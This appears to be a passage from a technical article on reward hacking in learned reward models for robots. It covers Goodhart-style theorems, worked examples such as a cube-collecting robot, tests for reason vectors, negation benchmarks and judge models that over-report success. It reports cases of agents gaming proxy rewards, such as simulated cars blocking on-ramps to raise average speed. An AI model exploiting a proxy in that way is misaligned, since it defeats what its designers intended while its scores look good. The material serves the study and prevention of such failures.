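Suppose optimisation multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As λ grows, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and score. For linear rewards, this covariance is wᵀΣv, with Σ measured on the agent's current behaviour. The average true reward rises while the covariance is positive and falls once it is negative. In the Gaussian case, Σ stays constant, so if the correlation is positive at the start, the average true reward always rises as λ grows.

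Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove a matching result for a softened best-of-n, which usually but not always picks the top answer. The turning point comes where the covariance between the true reward and the proxy's ranking reaches zero. Their theorem allows a rise followed by a fall, steady improvement, immediate decline, or a fall followed by a rise, although they call the rise and fall inevitable. In one of their tests, the proxy was wrong only about the answers it scored in the top 5%. From about 50 samples per question, the best softened version still beat ordinary best-of-n by 10%.

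A rare behaviour can be enough to turn the covariance negative. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Selecting on the proxy can lower quality even though the two have a correlation of 0.88. Best-of-n raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4, mostly by replacing mediocre outputs with good ones. As n grows further, it more often selects an output that uses the exploit. Average quality drops below 0.74 at n = 19 and reaches 0.47 at n = 100.

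Limits on what an agent can do can also make training on a proxy reward lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each way of behaving as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The reachable points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training first moves roughly in the proxy reward's direction, which raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward.

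Suppose a robot has ten minutes to collect cubes. Under v, a large blue cube takes two minutes and earns 0.8, while a small red cube takes one minute and earns 0.6. The steepest path adds both kinds until time runs out, at an average of 3.6 large cubes and 2.7 red ones. The robot can then raise its score only by exchanging each large cube for two red ones, which loses 0.8 and gains 1.2, until it has ten red cubes. With the cosine at 0.8 throughout, the score rises from 4.5 to 6 while the number of large cubes falls from 3.6 to zero.

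*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a related result for proxies that omit some attributes. When attributes compete for limited resources, optimising the proxy drives the omitted ones to their minimum. A reason such as "the cube is larger" omits nearly everything else the person cares about.

Karwowski and colleagues found such falls in 19.3% of 30,400 small simulated cases with randomly drawn rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues found that unrestricted optimisation left the true reward below the base policy's in all five of their environments. In a traffic simulator, for example, a reward for average speed led the controlled cars to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. But most of these environments came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the 19.3% is the better guide to how common such falls are, at least for random errors.

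If the angle θ between the two rewards is known, training can stop before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the cube example, sin θ is 0.6 and the gain along the time limit is 0.18, so their rule would stop the robot at 3.6 large cubes. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

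Extreme errors can also cancel the benefit of optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus an independent error. If extreme errors are very rare (a light tail) and the true reward has no upper limit, harder optimisation can raise the true reward without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, much heavier than the true reward's, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from the error, and the true reward returns to its average before optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this useless over-optimisation from the harmful kind, which lowers the true reward. Harm also depends on how the error and the goal are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to accompany small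 values of the goal, and optimisation pushes the goal to zero.

A CLIP reward is a cosine, so its error is bounded at each step, which rules out the heavy-tailed case. But small errors can add up over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and the proxy wrongly gives 5 per step at the intermediate state, the agent gets more proxy reward by staying there forever. A robot rewarded for "makes contact with puck" could likewise keep touching the puck and never push it.

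Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that needs only the correlation r on the reference behaviour:

true gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Both gains are in standard deviations, g is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures the total shift in the agent's behaviour. The first term is the selection formula, and the second is the most true reward the agent could have lost through changes the proxy does not measure. The true reward can fall only if χ² exceeds g²/(1 − r²), which is 5.3g² for r = 0.9 but only 1.3g² for r = 0.5. This guarantee is conservative. For a Gaussian shift with r = 0.9, it no longer rules out a fall once g exceeds 1.65, although the true reward never falls in that case.

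It also requires the agent to stay within situations that occur in the reference behaviour. Hwang and colleagues trained their controllers on recorded trajectories, which limits how far the controllers can stray. An agent that explores freely would test the same reward models harder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed, flawed objective causes a catastrophe where random behaviour would be safe.

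### When the trajectory encoder can adapt

When both encoders are frozen, the sentence determines ρ. But when the trajectory encoder φ is trained and there is only one reason, ρ depends mainly on the comparisons, and even a nonsense vector can end up with a ρ near 1.

Let t₁ and t₂ be the unit vectors of "the cube is larger" and "the cube is smaller". If their cosine is 0.96, t₁ − t₂ is only about 0.28 long. As with the sentences about the left and right hand, this limits how far the two scores can differ, unless φ grows along t₁ − t₂.

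Whether φ does so depends on the data and on any limit on φ's length. Suppose the larger cube wins 90% of the comparisons, with t₁ as the reason, and the smaller cube wins the other 10%, with t₂ as the reason. Suppose also that φ has a maximum length of 1, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues' penalty encourages. Two trajectories can then be at most 2 apart. The table shows the probability of the correct choice when φ minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the reason scores.

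| Cosine of the two reasons | Correct for "larger" | Correct for "smaller" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.96 | 86% | 18% |

At 0.96, the model has learned to reward larger cubes whichever reason the person gives. This would barely change overall accuracy, because nine in ten comparisons are still about as predictable as before. If the two reasons were equally common, the model would be correct only 57% of the time on each. Without the limit on length, φ could reach 88% on both, but only by moving the two trajectories 14 units apart.

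Training cannot adapt φ to a sentence first seen after training. Suppose φ has learned to represent size along one sentence vector and redness along a perpendicular one. If a new instruction to pick the bigger block has a cosine of 0.8 with the first vector and 0.6 with the second, its reward is 0.8 size + 0.6 redness, and the robot again prefers a small red cube to a large blue one when the difference in redness is large enough.

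## How can a direction be tested, and what can replace it?

A designer can catch most of these faults before training an agent. The tests need only some sentences, a few dozen recordings and the formula that will compute the reward. The designer can run them immediately if both encoders are frozen. If the trajectory encoder is trained, the designer has to train the reward model first, because the recordings have no meaningful vectors until then.

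### Testing "the cube is larger"

The most useful test material is one robot motion rendered four times, with only the cube changed: large and red, small and red, large and blue, or small and blue. A simulator can easily produce 60 such scenes, each with the cube in a different place.

| Test | Material | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "The cube is bigger", "the object is larger" | Every wording ranks the cubes in the same order |
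| Opposites and negations | "The cube is smaller", "the cube is not larger" | The order of large and small cubes reverses |
| Swapped roles | "The red cube is larger than the blue cube" and its reverse, with pictures of both arrangements | Each sentence scores its own picture higher |
| Intended feature only | Large red against small red, large blue against small blue | The larger cube scores higher in all 60 scenes |
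| Spurious feature only | Large red against large blue, small red against small blue | The average gap in score is at most a tenth of the gap for size |
| Control | Random vectors and unrelated sentences, such as "the gripper is closed" | The reason separates large from small cubes by more than 95% of the controls do |

The thresholds are conventions, but the test needs enough scenes to support them. If the true error rate were 5%, a test on 60 independent scenes would produce no errors only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

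In the three-dimensional example with cubes, the vector (2, 1, 2) for "the cube is larger" passes the size test, because a large red cube scores 5 and a small red one scores 1. The vector (−2, 1, 2) for "the cube is smaller" reverses these scores, as it should. But the first vector fails the colour test, because a large blue cube scores 3, 2 points less than the large red one, so colour counts half as much as size. The difference between the two vectors, (4, 0, 0), passes the colour test because it gives colour no weight. However, the test with "smaller" is uninformative for a difference vector, since swapping the two sentences always reverses every score.

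The size test needs a control because a random vector can pass it by luck. If enlarging a cube always moves its vector in nearly the same direction, about half of all random vectors will score the larger cube higher in nearly every scene. The vectors of unrelated sentences are a stricter control than random vectors because, like the reason's vector, they contain whatever all sentence vectors have in common.

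If the trajectory encoder is trained, the control requires retraining with a different vector. By the rotation argument, a suitable nonsense vector should do as well as the real one if every comparison has the same reason. The data therefore need at least two reasons, such as "the cube is larger" for half the comparisons and "the cube is smaller" for the other half. The designer shuffles the reasons among the comparisons and retrains. The reason vectors pass if the model trained with the true reasons predicts new choices better than the model trained with shuffled ones, by more than the usual variation between training runs.

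No published study appears to have run all six tests on one reason vector, but several have carried out parts of this procedure. Hwang and colleagues trained on 16 wordings, but reported only the resulting accuracy, not whether two wordings rank the same trajectories alike. Their colour-swap test compares a large blue cube with a small red one, so it changes both colour and size. Failing the test shows that colour outweighs size, but passing it does not show how much weight colour still has. They did not test opposites, swapped roles or a control vector. Sam and colleagues tested "larger" on pictures of animals, Cachet and colleagues tested left against right, and Adeniji and colleagues used Shakespeare as a control.

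### Fitting the direction to labelled pairs

If the sentence fails, the same recordings can provide a replacement. The designer subtracts the small cube's vector from the large cube's vector in each pair of the same colour, then averages the differences. Colour cancels within each pair. If one difference has a cosine c with the true size direction, and the rest of it is independent noise, the average of n differences has a cosine of

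c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n)

With c = 0.2, this is 0.54 for 10 pairs and 0.90 for 100.

The face experiments of Sonthalia and colleagues support this approach, since directions fitted to pictures ordered faces by age better than any text direction they tried. The approach needs a new set of pairs for each reason, and perhaps for each kind of object. The features also have to vary separately across the pairs. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward model on the Pick task alone, where the larger cube was always red. The model's input included each cube's exact size, yet it ranked only 54% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly.

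### Reasons as labels to predict

A reward model can learn from reasons without encoding them as sentences. Nayak and colleagues (October 2026) train a network for a simulated off-road robot to predict both the reward and the reasons a person ticked for preferring a trajectory. The person chooses from a fixed list that includes safe clearance, a shorter path and smoothness. The network predicts each reason separately, so two opposite reasons cannot end up with nearly the same vector.

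However, the reasons affect only the hidden layer that the two outputs share, so the reward can still depend on another feature in that layer. If every label were "the cube is larger", the second output could learn to output yes every time, because the training loss applies only to preferred trajectories. The network would then learn nothing about size from the labels.

The experiment used 350 comparisons. It also tested penalising large or abruptly changing rewards, which requires no reasons. The table shows results for two weights of the learned reward relative to the task's own reward. The last two columns give the share of blind comparisons in which three annotators favoured the resulting behaviour.

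| Training | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Favoured, weight 0.1 | Favoured, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped, but the penalty alone did better than reasons alone on both measures in the table and requires no human time. On distance from obstacles and path length, each method did better at one of the two weights.

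### Justifications that set the strength of a preference

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues use the reason to decide how strongly a comparison should count. In a car-racing game, a person first says whether each of two clips is safe. If only one is safe, that clip gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. If neither is safe, the label is 0.5.

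The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label. A label of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a lead of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 points, while a larger lead always lowers the loss when the label is 1. The paper's proof does not establish its claim that such reward models put safety first in the final ranking. It shows only that, at a predicted probability of 0.5, the gradient of the loss is twice as large for a label of 1 as for a label of 0.75.

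In the experiments, the method made driving safer. After 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but its game score was lower than with plain preferences that allowed ties. Answers took 7.88 seconds on average, compared with 7.09 for a plain choice. The car still avoided the grass after the experimenters corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers involving unsafe clips were wrong.

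The label does not record which feature made a clip unsafe. When the experimenters changed the colours of the road and the grass, driving became much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. In the cube example, a label of 1 would strengthen the reward for redness as much as for size.

### Features that people compare directly

Peng and colleagues ask people which of two mushrooms is better overall, and which has the better colour, shape and so on. A separate predictor scores each feature, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The predictor for size therefore cannot learn colour instead. The final weights could still favour colour if size and colour always varied together, but swapping between the two mushrooms any features the person did not mention creates comparisons in which they vary separately. If one of six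 features matters and the mushrooms differ on the other five, one answer yields 31 additional comparisons (2⁵ − 1). The benefit was greatest when few features mattered.

People took longer and were more frustrated when they compared every feature than when they made one overall choice. Describing what mattered took no longer than the overall choice and was no more frustrating, though each version of the study had only 12 participants. The descriptions can be in ordinary language; in a flight-booking task, GPT-4 used them to list which of eight features were relevant. But someone still has to define and measure those features.

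The sentence vector for "the cube is larger" may be easy to replace. The standard version of the ReCouPLe cube experiments already supplies each cube's size as a number, so a designer could reward the size of the chosen cube in code. This is harder to do with camera images, or for a reason such as "lifts puck cleanly".

### Several vectors per sentence

Late interaction, a method from search engines, keeps a separate vector for each word. If the other input is a picture, it keeps one for each patch of the picture. The score is

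S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where the qᵢ are the vectors of the sentence's words and the dⱼ are those of the patches, or of the words in a second text. The formula finds the best match for each word and adds up the matches. If the encoder has already combined "red" with "cube" in the vector for "cube", that vector can match the patch showing a red cube. Kang and colleagues' network, which used a similar grid of word and patch similarities, did far better on spatial words than a network that received one vector per input.

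*MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) describes late interaction as a compromise between single-vector encoders and models that process both texts together. A search engine can still compute the document vectors in advance, though it needs a larger index to store them, as *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) notes. A reward model needs little extra computation, since comparing a ten-word reason with a picture of 49 patches takes 490 dot products instead of one.

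However, the formula does not solve negation. In "not larger", "not" and "larger" each contribute their own best match, so the score falls as it should only if the encoder has changed the vector for "larger" because of the "not".

### Reading the reason and the behaviour together

A joint reader takes both inputs at once, so "not" can affect how the network processes the rest of the text before it produces a score. *NevIR* (2023), a search benchmark, provides the clearest comparison between joint readers and single-vector encoders. Each test has two documents that are almost identical except for a negation, such as a locked and an unlocked box, and two queries that each match one of them. A system passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, and random guessing passes 25% of the time. An encoder that prefers the same document for both queries always fails, so systems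 can score below 25%.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer systems. Single-vector encoders scored between 6.5% and 22.6%, apart from one that reached 39.0%. Two late-interaction models scored 12.8% and 19.8%. Cross-encoders, which read a query and one document together, ranged from 24.9% to 65.2%. Language models that read the query and both documents ranged from 11.4% to 77.3%, and people score 100%.

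These ranges mix systems of very different sizes. Some pairs of systems share a language model or come from the same family, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Underlying language model | One vector per text | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 13.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 19.0% | 36.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.7% and 39.0% | 46.3% |

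Joint reading roughly doubled the scores of two of the larger models but did not improve the smallest model's. Training matters too, since the better Mistral encoder beat the joint readers based on Llama 2 and Qwen2 despite using one vector per text. Scoring the affirmative and negated queries separately and combining the results also helps. In *NSFL* (2026), this raised the scores of two single-vector encoders from 19–26% to 44–51%.

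Tuning on NevIR raised single-vector and late-interaction models to about 50%, and a cross-encoder based on T5 to about 75%. Only the cross-encoder also improved on ExcluIR, which tests queries that exclude something, such as Dutch flowers other than tulips. So when T5 processes both texts together, it can learn to handle negation more generally than the other tuned models did. Tuning can also make ordinary search worse. The version of the single-vector encoder selected for NevIR alone scored only 0.06 out of 1 on an ordinary search test. Choosing a version that balanced both tests raised this to 0.20 and lowered the NevIR score by about one point.

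*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested joint readers as a second stage of search. The first stage, a mixture of vector and keyword search, passed 10.8% of NevIR pairs. A cross-encoder raised this to 43.4%, and Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4, raised it to 59.0%. When Qwen gave the two passages different grades, the final order was right 92% of the time. But it gave them the same grade in 27% of cases, and 61% of the remaining errors were among these ties. In most ties, both passages got the top grade. The same could happen with a reward if a judge gives full marks to both a clean and a clumsy lift. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the clean one, so it is better to ask the judge to compare the two directly.

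The strongest evidence on composition is still Deng's finding that language models given both sentences detect a change in meaning much more reliably than cosine similarity does.

### Errors of model judges

The most common joint readers in robotics are vision-language models that watch a recording and judge whether the robot followed its instruction. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, no model exceeded 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. This suggests that such models may struggle to judge reasons such as "makes contact with puck sooner". The five detectors built for robot failures did worse than the general models they were based on in every case where the two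 could be compared. Cropping the recording to the relevant area helped the best model by about two percentage points.

When successes are rare, a judge with an accuracy of 0.77 can approve more failures than successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures. The judge will correctly approve 7.7% of all attempts and wrongly approve 20.7%, so only about 27% of the approved attempts are successes.

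The errors are also biased toward reporting success. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to do this when the evidence is ambiguous, and that more reasoning did not correct it. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example in which the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 awarded full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel while the robot was still holding it in the air. The same model also made the opposite error, giving a correctly opened drawer 2 out of 5. *VLAW* (2026) reduced false successes by accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, though the check covered only 40 recordings.

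Training an agent makes the remaining errors more important, because the agent searches for whatever the judge rewards. Training may therefore remove the obvious failures but leave those that look like successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that progress on programs for robots depends on checks that can be run often and are "reliable enough to trust under search". A designer should repeat the tests on recordings from the trained agent.

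Paraphrases are a problem for joint readers too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording an instruction could substantially change a model's estimate of the robot's progress, and could even flip the verdict on identical behaviour between failure and success. *GridWM-Judge*, which tests judges on simple grid worlds, notes that verdicts can also change with the order of the evidence or the way a scene is drawn. Its matched trajectories differ by a minimal change, much like the pairs of cubes. Training can reduce this sensitivity, at least for text. *reWordBench* (2025) tested text reward models on transformed inputs and found that adding an explicit penalty during training made them more robust.

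### What one vector still offers

Scoring with a single vector takes much less computation than scoring with a joint reader. The encoder processes each reason once, and each score then takes one dot product. In Bian and colleagues' experiment, the cross-encoder took about 7 milliseconds per passage and Qwen about 0.4 seconds, though the two timings are not directly comparable. At those rates, a million rewards would take about two hours with the cross-encoder and nearly five days with Qwen. Video would probably take longer than text.

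Sentence vectors also let tasks share a reason. In the Meta-World experiments, "finishes at goal spot" applies to every task and "lifts puck cleanly" to two of them, so comparisons from one task can help train the same axis for another. The list of features isn't fixed either, so a person can give a new reason in ordinary words. Nayak and colleagues' network would need another output for each new reason, and Peng and colleagues' method would need another measured feature.

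A designer can combine the two approaches by using a joint reader to label recorded comparisons and training a faster reward model on the labels. At 0.4 seconds each, 2,000 labels take about 13 minutes. The joint reader's errors end up in the training data, but people can check a sample of the labels before any agent learns from them.
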